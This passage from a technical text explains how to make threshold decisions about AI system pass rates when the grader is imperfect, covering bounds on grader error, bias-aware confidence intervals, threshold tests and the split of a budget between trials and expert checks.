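With unlimited trials, the example grader's actual error rates would allow a decision on any system with a true pass rate below 0.333 or above 0.567. A team that knows only the minimums can't guarantee this in advance, because some graders that meet them would leave systems undecided at true pass rates anywhere from 0.267 to 0.694.

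The width of the undecided band depends on the threshold as well as on the grader. At τ = 0.05, the same minimums give a band from 0.045 to 0.2875, and nearly all of its width comes from the bound on specificity. A system that never succeeds scores 0.20 with the example grader, which is inside the band, so we can't use this grader to show that a rate is below 0.05.

### What upper limits add

Minimum rates allow for the possibility that the grader is perfect. Teams often know that it isn't, and ruling this out narrows the band. Let b1 and b0 be the maximum sensitivity and specificity. A system exactly at the threshold then has a grader pass rate between

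a1τ + (1 − b0)(1 − τ) and b1τ + (1 − a0)(1 − τ)

so the band has a width of (b1 − a1)τ + (b0 − a0)(1 − τ). Better limits can settle the example without a single extra trial:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Undecided band | Identified range for p = 0.5375 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 0.75 or more | 0.450–0.625 | 0.383–0.597 | Undecided |
| 0.90–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.525–0.615 | 0.394–0.517 | Undecided |
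| 0.93–0.97 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.555–0.595 | 0.423–0.477 | Below |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.575 only | 0.45 only | Below |

In the last two rows, the team can report "below" even though the grader pass rate is above the threshold. This requires evidence that the grader is lenient enough, in the form of a lower bound on sensitivity and an upper bound on specificity. Reporting "above" requires a lower bound on specificity and an upper bound on sensitivity. When the lower and upper bounds coincide for both sensitivity and specificity, the identified range shrinks to the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

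Chen and colleagues test their bounds on a set of 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%, with a measured sensitivity of 0.795 and specificity of 0.871. Treating that sensitivity and specificity as minimums puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Chen and colleagues then replace these two estimates with their lower confidence limits, 0.755 and 0.823, which widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Both ranges include 50%, so a decision with a threshold of 50% would remain open.

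The same labels would also support upper limits, which their calculation doesn't use. Two-sided limits at a similar confidence put GPT-4's sensitivity between about 0.76 and 0.83 and its specificity between about 0.82 and 0.91. The range for the toxic share then shrinks to less than half its previous width, roughly 0.59 to 0.71, and lies entirely above one half. This range doesn't yet allow for sampling error in the 56.2%.

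Upper limits also help check the assumptions. If the specificity is at most 0.85, no system can have a grader pass rate below 0.15. If a system's rate is far below that after many trials, the limit is wrong for that system.

Grading each trial several times can also narrow the range, even if the grader's errors aren't independent. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a judge marks every item five times and the true rate is 0.65. They assume only that true passes get at least 70% pass votes on average and that true failures get at least 70% fail votes on average. The average vote alone gives a range of 0.383 to 0.812, and the full distribution of votes narrows it to 0.479 to 0.784. If the true rate were above 0.784, the true passes would average less than 70% pass votes even if they were the items with the most pass votes. The extra narrowing from the full distribution depends on the votes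 varying between repeats.

With several graders, the team can calculate a range from each one and keep only the values that all of them allow. For the toxic responses, this gave the same range as GPT-4 alone. Adding up the three models' votes and applying their average error rates gave a much wider range, 0.348 to 0.731, because the total doesn't show which model cast which vote. It is therefore better to store each grader's verdict separately.

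### Partial identification

Economists call this approach **partial identification**. Analysts work out every answer compatible with the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend, rather than adding assumptions until only one answer remains. Chen and colleagues place their bounds in a line of work on faulty data that includes a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski and a 2008 paper by Francesca Molinari. Horowitz and Manski studied what can be learned when an unknown part of the data is wrong but the analyst can put an upper limit on its size. Molinari studied misclassified data, where the analyst can restrict the probability of each kind of misclassification.

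The 1995 approach suits benchmarks with broken tasks. If at most a share λ of the verdicts is wrong, the true pass rate lies within λ of the grader's, so the three-outcome rule applies with β = λ. On SWE-bench Pro, the best model scored 80.3%, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Suppose the tests are always right on sound tasks but could be wrong on any broken one. The model's true pass rate is then at least 50.3%, which, ignoring sampling error, is just enough to decide "above" for a threshold of 50%. If we instead use the 34.1% of tasks that the human engineers judged broken, the minimum falls to 46.2% and the result is undecided.

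The medical literature has similar results for reference standards that make mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that if sensitivity and specificity are known only to within a range, so is the prevalence calculated from them. More checks against the same faulty reference don't remove that uncertainty. The paper also finds that treating the two ranges separately makes the prevalence bounds wider than necessary, because sensitivity and specificity are linked.

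In a checked sample, the number of trials the grader passed is fixed. If the team also knows how many trials truly passed, a higher sensitivity implies a higher specificity, because more of the grader's passes went to good work and fewer to bad work. Suppose the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.98 and the specificity rises with it from 0.75 to 0.85. A system at the 0.50 threshold would then have a grader pass rate between 0.565 and 0.575. Treating the two ranges as separate gave a band from 0.525 to 0.615. Linking them reduces the band's width from 0.09 to 0.01, which is enough to report "below" for the example system.

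### Combining the bound with sampling error

Adding r and β in full is safe, but it gives more coverage than the team asked for. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) points out that an estimate can't have a large positive bias and a large negative bias at the same time. If the grader is as lenient as the bound allows, p̂ will hardly ever be more than r + β too low, so nearly all of the permitted 5% of misses can come from p̂ being too high.

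Their **bias-aware interval** uses this. The error p̂ − θ, measured in standard errors, roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a center at most t = β/se away from zero, where se is the standard error of p̂. The half-width is the distance from zero that contains 95% of this curve when the center is at t. In the notation Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve below x, it is c standard errors, where c solves

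Φ(c − t) − Φ(−c − t) = 0.95

| β in standard errors | Half-width with β added in full | Bias-aware half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.960 | 1.960 |
| 0.5 | 2.460 | 2.181 |
| 1 | 2.960 | 2.646 |
| 1.5 | 3.460 | 3.145 |
| 2 | 3.960 | 3.645 |

When β is at least about two standard errors, the bias-aware half-width is β plus 1.645 standard errors. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because all of the 5% error probability falls in one tail. This shortens the half-width by at most 0.315 standard errors, which matters little once the bias dominates. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026) reports the longer interval, which uses 1.96, for this reason. Its intervals consist almost entirely of the allowance for bias, and the choice of multiplier doesn't change any of its conclusions.

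Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, had reached a similar result from the identified range. Earlier intervals were designed to contain the whole range 95% of the time, but theirs has to contain only the true value that often, which is less demanding. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one of its ends, so each end needs a margin of only 1.645 standard errors.

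For the example system, 1,000 trials with an observed rate of 0.5375 and minimum rates of 0.90 and 0.75 give an estimated range of 0.383 to 0.597. The formulas divide the sampling error by 0.75 for the lower limit and by 0.90 for the upper limit, so the standard errors are 0.021 and 0.018. The Imbens–Manski interval runs from 0.349 to 0.626. With a multiplier of 1.96 it would run from 0.342 to 0.632.

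The smaller multiplier fails when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends at once. With a nearly perfect grader, coverage would fall towards 90%, and the interval would be narrower than the ordinary one for a perfect grader, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski correct this by letting the multiplier k depend on the width W of the range:

Φ(k + W/se) − Φ(−k) = 0.95

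Here se is the larger of the two standard errors. The multiplier is 1.96 when W is zero, 1.68 when W equals one standard error, and almost exactly 1.645 once W reaches two standard errors. If the bias can be up to β in either direction, W is 2β and this interval is the same as Armstrong and Kolesár's.

By the same reasoning, threshold decisions need slightly fewer trials. A system is on only one side of the threshold, so the team can make only one kind of wrong report about it. If the team accepts a 5% chance of that error, it can use the one-sided radius √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 10% smaller than the two-sided one. Resolving a gap of 0.15 then takes 267 trials instead of 328 with a perfect grader, and 2,397 instead of 2,952 with β = 0.05. The gap must still exceed 2β.

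### Where a bound on grader error can come from

A team can't determine β from its own unchecked verdicts, because those verdicts are consistent with any bias. Armstrong and Kolesár describe a similar problem in regression, where no method can set the bound from the data and keep its coverage without further assumptions. They add that anyone using a method that seems to avoid choosing a bound still chooses one implicitly. A team that reports p̂ ± r as an interval for θ has, in effect, chosen β = 0.

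Armstrong and Kolesár show the consequences using a study of Head Start, the US preschool program. The study's original estimate was that helping poor counties apply for funding lowered child mortality by 1.90 deaths per 100,000, with a p-value of 0.036. When they allowed for bias, even under an optimistic bound, they got an interval from −4.14 to +0.35 and a p-value of 0.10.

*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) lists three sources for limits on misreporting: earlier studies, administrative records and theory. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used earlier studies. He assumed that COVID-19 tests gave no false positives and had a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95, a range the medical literature supported at the time. Under these assumptions, the share of tested people who were infected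 was between 1.05 and 1.43 times the share who tested positive. His bounds hold even if the sensitivity varies between populations, as long as it stays within the limits.

That tolerance matters because graders' error rates can differ a lot between systems. The judge that failed 90% of short wrong answers but only 60% of long ones has a specificity between 0.60 and 0.90 for any mix of lengths. With a minimum sensitivity of 0.90, these limits leave grader pass rates from 0.50 to 0.70 undecided. That range includes the system with mostly long answers, which has a grader pass rate of 0.5925 and which the Rogan–Gladen correction wrongly put above the threshold. Like correcting each length separately, this method works only if the team knows that length matters.

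Checked verdicts are usually the best source of bounds on grader error. Chen and colleagues recommend one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits, calculated from data that the team doesn't also use to estimate the pass rate. If several limits have to hold at once, the team divides the permitted error among them. The toxicity example had three models with two error rates each, so each of the six limits got a sixth of the permitted 5%. Getting tight limits can take a lot of checking. If a grader is right on 95 of 100 true passes and 80 of 100 true failures, the lower limits on its accuracy at 97.5% confidence are only about 0.89 and 0.71.

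It's safer to bound a grader's error rates than to bound how often a given verdict is right. Stoye makes this point about earlier work that assumed a negative test result was correct between 60% and 90% of the time. For a grader, the same assumption would mean that between 10% and 40% of the trials it fails are true passes. If the grader failed every trial, the assumption would put the system's true pass rate between 0.10 and 0.40, however bad its work was. If 10% of tests came back positive, the assumption implied a test sensitivity between 0.22 and 0.53, which Stoye considers far below any plausible value.

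The team also has to set the bound before it sees the result. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) warns that estimating the bound from the same outcomes breaks the coverage guarantee, and that "robust" refers only to errors within the stated bound. If the team with the example grader had falsely claimed β = 0.02, it would wrongly report "above" in about 5% of runs with 1,000 trials, 31% with 4,000 and 78% with 10,000. More trials make this error more likely, as they do when the team ignores the bias.

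Armstrong and Kolesár's simulations suggest that it's better to set the bound too high than too low. A bound three times too small reduced coverage from 95% to between 75% and 78%, while one three times too large gave nearly 97% coverage and intervals 25% longer. These figures are specific to their regression setting, where a larger bound also changes how the method weights the data. In the three-outcome rule, tripling β triples the part of the band that more trials can't remove.

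A team that can't defend a bound on grader bias can instead report how much bias its conclusion would survive. *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (2026) calculates this figure for combined medical and scientific studies, calling it the maximum bias for significance. For the three-outcome rule, it is the distance from p̂ to the threshold, minus r. An observed rate of 0.62 in 1,000 trials supports "above" as long as the bias is less than 0.077. An observed rate of 0.5375 in 4,000 trials supports it only if the bias is less than 0.016, and the example grader's actual bias is more than five times that. Readers must then judge the grader's bias themselves, though they may know less about the grader than the team does.

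### Are worst-case bounds too wide to use?

One objection to bounds like these is that they leave almost every decision unsettled, because they guard against extreme combinations, such as a grader that misses as many true passes as the limits allow but never passes a bad trial. Freeman's analysis supports part of this objection. Even if the grader is in fact unbiased, the team must allow for the full bound in both directions, because it can't show that the bias is absent.

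With a weak grader, the bounds can be useless. Suppose a team using the judge from the biology comparison had allowed for sensitivities from 0.70 to 1 and specificities from 0.30 to 0.45, which cover the judge's measured rates on both models. Given Gemma's true accuracy and the error rates measured on its answers, the judge would be expected to pass about 72% of those answers, and the identified range for Gemma's accuracy would run from 0.08 to 1. The team could have seen from that range that it needed a better judge or more expert marks, whereas the shared correction put the wrong model ahead.

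But even a wide range can settle a threshold decision if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. In early 2020, there was wide discussion of whether COVID-19 was any deadlier than influenza. Few people had been tested, those who had been were not a random sample, and nobody knew the tests' accuracy precisely. Stoye assumed only his limits on sensitivity and that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as others. By mid-April, the resulting bounds on Italy's infection fatality rate were still wide, but even the lower bound was well above the rate for influenza.

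In *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023) calculated bounds on the performance of classifiers trained on noisy labels, with no true labels to test them on. The bounds, which are the best and worst performance compatible with the data, were often tight enough to choose between classifiers. The method needs outside information, a statistical model of how the noisy labels relate to the truth, and the bounds can be wrong if that model is wrong. Choosing the better of two classifiers is also easier than showing that one exceeds a fixed level of performance.

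An evaluation has a threshold of 0.50 and a grader with sensitivity of at least 0.90 and specificity of at least 0.75. With 1,000 trials, the team can report "above" for an observed pass rate of 0.70 and "below" for one of 0.35 without knowing anything more about the grader. It can't report either for an observed rate of 0.5375, and narrowing the interval there would require an assumption about the grader that the team hasn't been able to justify.

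## Testing against a threshold and dividing the budget

A team with checked verdicts can also convert the threshold to the grader's scale and compare the observed pass rate with it, instead of correcting the pass rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops this test for language-model judges.

They count failures and certify a system when its failure rate is below a limit, but the same steps work for any counted event. If a pass is what has to stay rare, perhaps because it shows a dangerous capability, then certifying the system means reporting that its pass rate is below the threshold. Their true positive rate becomes the grader's sensitivity q1, and their false positive rate becomes 1 − q0. With a 5% chance of a false report, the threshold test has four steps:

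1. Estimate q1 from m1 checked true passes and q0 from m0 checked true failures.
2. Work out the grader pass rate of a system exactly at the threshold: τ′ = q1τ + (1 − q0)(1 − τ).
3. Compute a margin: 1.645 × √(τ′(1 − τ′)/n + τ²q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − τ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0).
4. Report "below" if p̂ is less than τ′ minus the margin.

Step 2 works because the grader pass rate rises with the true pass rate whenever J is positive, so θ is below τ exactly when p is below τ′. The margin accounts for sampling error in the n trials and in both groups of checks. It uses the terms of the variance formula for the corrected estimate, evaluated at the threshold. The team reports "above" only if p̂ is greater than τ′ plus the margin.

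For the example grader and a threshold of 0.50, τ′ is 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.575. If the checks return the grader's true error rates, the limits for 1,000 trials are:

| Checked verdicts | Margin | Report "below" under | Report "above" over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 50 | 0.059 | 0.516 | 0.634 |
| 500 + 500 | 0.031 | 0.544 | 0.606 |
| Error rates known exactly | 0.026 | 0.549 | 0.601 |

At the example system's expected pass rate of 0.5375, the verdict is "undecided" with 50 + 50 checks and "below" with 500 + 500, only because the team knows more about its grader.

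### The price of estimating the error rates

The example system has the following chances of a correct "below" under several methods, by the normal approximation:

| Method | 100 expert marks | 1,000 expert marks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert marks alone, no grader | 26% | 94% |
| Threshold test, 1,000 trials | 28% | 64% |
| Threshold test, unlimited trials | 32% | 98% |
| PPI++, 1,000 trials | 42% | 98% |
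| Error rates known exactly, 1,000 trials | 77% | 77% |

With 100 marks, the threshold test is hardly better than ignoring the grader. With 1,000 marks and only 1,000 trials, it is much worse than ignoring the grader, and it needs nearly 7,000 trials to do as well.

Feng and colleagues call the distance to the last row the "oracle gap", and prove that it exists for any informative but imperfect grader when trials are plentiful. If the team knew the error rates, enough trials would make a correct report almost certain, but if it has to estimate them from the checks, the uncertainty in those estimates eventually stops more trials from improving the chance of a correct report. Formulas from Shen and colleagues also give the gap for the most accurate large-sample estimates. With 100 random checks and 1,000 other trials, the variance is 49% of what the expert marks alone would give when the error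 rates are estimated, and 15% when they are known.

The methods ranked in the same order in the paper's experiments. In simulations with a limit of 0.25, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the threshold test beat a test on the human labels alone only when the judge was good. PPI methods usually beat both, and no method beat the test with known error rates. The results were similar when small language models classified toxic comments and hate speech, and when judges assessed the safety of a chatbot's answers. False certifications stayed within 5% in the reported results, even with a simulated judge that flagged most of the good responses, though the test had low power with that judge.

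Feng and colleagues accept the lower power in exchange for explicit error rates, which help a team choose a judge. They don't emphasize that the threshold test is also useful in practice because it works with any mix of true passes and true failures in the checked set, as Rogan–Gladen does but PPI++ does not.

Restricting the estimated error rates to a range the team considers plausible recovered some of the lost power, mostly with fewer than 50 labels. But a wrong range can raise the rate of false certifications.

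### When the grader helps at all

With unlimited trials and a large random set of checks, the threshold test beats the expert marks alone if and only if

J²θ(1 − θ) > τ²q1(1 − q1)/θ + (1 − τ)²q0(1 − q0)/(1 − θ)

For the example system, the left side is 0.139 and the right side is 0.099, so the grader helps. For a system exactly at the threshold, the condition reduces to ρ² > 1/2, which is also the condition under which the Rogan–Gladen correction is worth using.

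The condition is hard to meet when passes are rare. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 20, the system's true pass rate is 0.02 and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95. The specificity then has to be almost 0.99 for the grader to help. At the example grader's specificity of 0.80, the right side of the condition is nearly 14 times the left.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper's abstract says that the method "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control", where a Type-I error is a false certification. The theorem is weaker. It limits the probability of a false certification to 5% plus a remainder of order

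1/√n + 1/√m1 + 1/√m0

With 50 checks of each kind, 1/√50 is 0.14, almost three times the 5%. The proof doesn't give the constant that multiplies these terms, so a team can't use the theorem to calculate a bound for its own sample sizes. The real excess over 5% may be far smaller. For the example grader, with a system exactly at 0.50 and 1,000 trials, the calculated chance of a false "above" is about 12% with 10 checks of each kind and 6% with 50 of each.

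The excess comes from the margin, which is calculated from the estimated error rates. The example grader has an 11% chance of making no mistakes on ten checked true failures. When that happens, the specificity term in the margin is zero, as if the team knew that the grader never passes bad work. The chance of a false "below" with 10 + 10 checks is only about 4%, because the estimates that produce a false "below" also widen the margin. If the grader's two error rates were swapped, "below" would have the 12% error instead. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can fail when labels are very few or failures are rare, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson limits for those cases.

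The guarantee also holds only on average over the checked sets a team might draw. The theorem's wording treats the checked set as fixed, but its proof averages over the error rates that different checked sets would give, and according to an appendix the guarantee holds "in expectation". The 5% guarantee therefore doesn't protect a team that draws an unlucky set of checks, and running more trials won't help.

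In one such case from the appendix, a small model misclassified 41% of tweets when detecting hate speech, above the limit of 30%. The model had classified 17 of 25 labelled tweets correctly, but the judge wrongly flagged 9 of those 17 as errors. The judge's estimated false-alarm rate was therefore high, which raised the limit on the judge's scale from 30% to 67%. The judge flagged only 44.7% of the large set, so the test certified a model that should have failed.

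The team could have caught this by computing the Rogan–Gladen correction, which gives (0.447 − 0.529)/(1 − 0.529) = −0.17. An error rate can't be negative, so the 25 labels don't fit the rest of the data. The corrected rate is worth computing even when the decision comes from the test.

Choosing a judge can also break the guarantee. If a team tries five judges on the same labels and keeps the best, that judge's error rates will look lower than they are. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate labels, or dividing the permitted error among the candidates.

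### Where the next unit of effort should go

Each term in the margin has the form V/m, and adding one more observation lowers it by about V/m². A team can compare these reductions directly. With 1,000 trials and the example grader, one more check is worth this many extra trials:

| One more check of a | With 50 + 50 checks | With 500 + 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| True failure | 65 trials | 0.65 trials |
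| True pass | 19 trials | 0.19 trials |

With 50 + 50 checks, the team should add another random check as long as it uses less of the budget than about 45 trials. With 500 + 500, the team should add a trial instead, even if a check would use no more of the budget.

This assumes that every trial is a new task. The 1,000 trials could instead be 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks that vary in difficulty as much as those in the earlier example. If the claim is about tasks in general, the trial term then rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0036, more than three times the sum of the two check terms. In that case, the budget should go to new tasks before checks.

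A better grader helps in two ways, by widening the gap between p and τ′ and by reducing the uncertainty in its error rates. Here are three ways to improve on 1,000 trials and 50 + 50 checks:

| Change | Chance of a correct "below" |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| 10,000 trials instead of 1,000 | 31% |
| 100 + 100 checks instead of 50 + 50 | 39% |
| Specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.80 | 40% |

Halving the rate of wrong passes helps about as much as doubling the expert's work, and both help much more than running ten times as many trials. If a clearer rubric might halve that rate, the team should try it first, because testing it takes no new expert marks.

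Feng and colleagues got an improvement of this kind on toxic comments by using two judges with different prompts and counting an error only when both flagged it. They report that this caught more real errors and raised fewer false alarms than either prompt alone. Requiring two flags can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch more errors than either of the same judges alone, so part of the gain must have come from chance or some other difference in the set-up.

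### Splitting the checks

The example grader's error rate on true failures is both higher and less certain than its error rate on true passes, so an even split wastes some checks. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the shortest interval when the grader's accuracy is high:

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p̂ − 1)√κ, where κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1)

They estimate κ from a pilot of about ten checks of each kind, and add one correct and one wrong verdict to each group, as they do for their interval.

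Suppose a team can make 100 checks and has observed p̂ = 0.5375. In the pilot, the grader is right on all 10 true passes and 8 of 10 true failures. The adjusted rates are 11/12 for true passes and 9/12 for true failures, so κ is 3. The ratio of true failures to true passes is 0.86 × 1.73 = 1.49, so the team should check 60 true failures and 40 true passes, including the 20 from the pilot.

With the grader's true error rates, the rule would give a split of 63 and 37. Minimizing the variance without the high-accuracy approximation gives 69 and 31. The differences hardly matter, because with unlimited trials the half-width of the corrected interval is 0.089 for an even split, 0.084 for 63 and 37, and 0.083 for 69 and 31.

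For the threshold test, τ takes the place of θ in the variance, so the best ratio is

m0/m1 = ((1 − τ)/τ) × √(q0(1 − q0)/(q1(1 − q1)))

This gives 65 and 35 at a threshold of 0.50. At a threshold of 0.05 it gives 97 and 3.

Nobody knows which trials truly pass until the expert has marked them. To find 60 true failures among the example system's attempts, the expert has to mark about 109 random trials, which also yields 49 true passes. The rule therefore saves expert time only if the team already has labelled answers or can deliberately create true passes and true failures. The team can't avoid this problem by using the grader's verdicts to choose trials, because if it checked only trials the grader had failed, it would find a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, however good the grader was.

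### Stopping when the result looks good

All the intervals and tests so far assume that the team fixes the number of trials in advance. Adding trials until the result crosses the threshold breaks that assumption and gives the team many chances to be misled by a lucky run.

Suppose the grader is perfect and the system's true pass rate is 0.45. A team that checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as passes outnumber fails has a 0.45/0.55, or 82%, chance of eventually stopping. If it runs 50 trials before its first check, the chance is still about 43%, compared with about 20% if it checks only once, after trial 50.

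Waiting until the whole interval clears the threshold is better but still not safe. Suppose a system's true pass rate is exactly at the threshold and the team computes an ordinary 95% interval after every 100 trials, up to 1,000. In about 19% of runs, the interval excludes the threshold at one or more of the ten looks. With no limit on the number of looks, the interval is certain to exclude the threshold eventually.

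A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that every one of them contains the grader pass rate p. The team can therefore check the interval after each trial and stop whenever it likes. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967.

One construction extends the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. For any number s, consider

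M = e^(s·Σ(Xᵢ − p) − ns²/8)

It starts at 1, and on average it never rises as trials arrive. Markov's inequality limits the chance that M is large at one chosen n. A stronger result, Ville's inequality, says that M has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Averaging M over a bell curve of values of s gives a radius that is valid at every n:

r = √((n + a) ln((n + a)/(aδ²))) / (2n)

Here a is a positive number that the team fixes beforehand to choose where the sequence is tightest. With a = 125, which suits about 1,000 trials, the radii at 95% confidence are:

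| Trials n | Normal approximation, fixed n | Hoeffding, fixed n | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| 4,000 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.025 |

At 1,000 trials, an interval that allows stopping at any time is about 12% wider than Hoeffding's and 55% wider than the normal approximation. A team that needs to check its results only two or three times can get a narrower interval by scheduling the checks and dividing the permitted error among them.

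A confidence sequence does not correct grader bias, because it covers p, not θ. After about 1,700 trials of the example system, the interval in a typical run lies entirely above 0.50, and a team that compares it with the uncorrected threshold will stop and reach the wrong conclusion.

### A complete plan

Suppose a pass shows a dangerous capability, and a developer will add safeguards unless it can show that the true pass rate is below 0.50. An expert's marks are the reference standard.

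The acceptable error rate depends on how bad each wrong decision would be. If leaving out necessary safeguards is 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, omitting safeguards is worthwhile only when the probability that θ is 0.50 or more is under 1 in 20. For a team with no strong prior view, a one-sided test at the 5% level is roughly equivalent to that rule. If the ratio were 99, the level would be 1%.

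Next the team chooses how large a gap from the threshold it wants to detect. If a system's true pass rate is 0.40, the team wants about an 80% chance of reporting "below" at the first look. It accepts that it may not reach a decision on systems closer to the threshold. It runs 1,100 trials, each on a different task, and the expert marks a random 100 of them without seeing the grader's verdicts. If the first result is undecided, the team will run another 1,100 trials and have the expert mark 100 of those, then stop. The team divides the 5% chance of error equally between the two looks, so the multiplier is 1.96 for each.

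The team uses PPI++ because the checks are a random sample of the system's own trials. For a system with a pass rate of 0.40, this gives an 82% chance of a "below" verdict at the first look, compared with 58% for the threshold test, even with the 60 + 40 split, and 52% for the expert marks alone. For the example system, with a pass rate of 0.45, the chance is about 30% at the first look and a little over half by the end. A team that has to reach a reliable verdict on such systems needs several hundred checks.

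Suppose the expert finds 42 true passes and 58 true failures. The grader passed 40 of the true passes and 11 of the true failures, or 51 trials in all, and it passes 50% of the other 1,000. The best weight λ is about 0.68, so the estimate is

0.42 + 0.68 × (0.50 − 0.51) = 0.413

The standard error is 0.034 and the upper limit is 0.48, so the team reports "below" and stops, even though the raw pass rate is exactly 0.50. If both looks had been inconclusive, the team would have added the safeguards and reported "undecided" instead of "above".

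The report should let a reader redo the decision:

| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Rule, with the date the team fixed it | "Below" if the upper limit is under 0.50; two looks at 2.5% each |
| Costs behind the rule | 19 to 1 |
| Trials | 1,100 tasks, one trial each; how the team chose the tasks |
| Raw result | 500 of 1,000 unchecked trials passed |
| Checked verdicts | All four counts: 40, 2, 11 and 47 |
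| Grader | Version and prompt; sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.81 |
| Corrected result | 0.41, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Looks taken | One of two |
| Reference standard | Who marked the trials, by what rule, and how often a second expert agreed |
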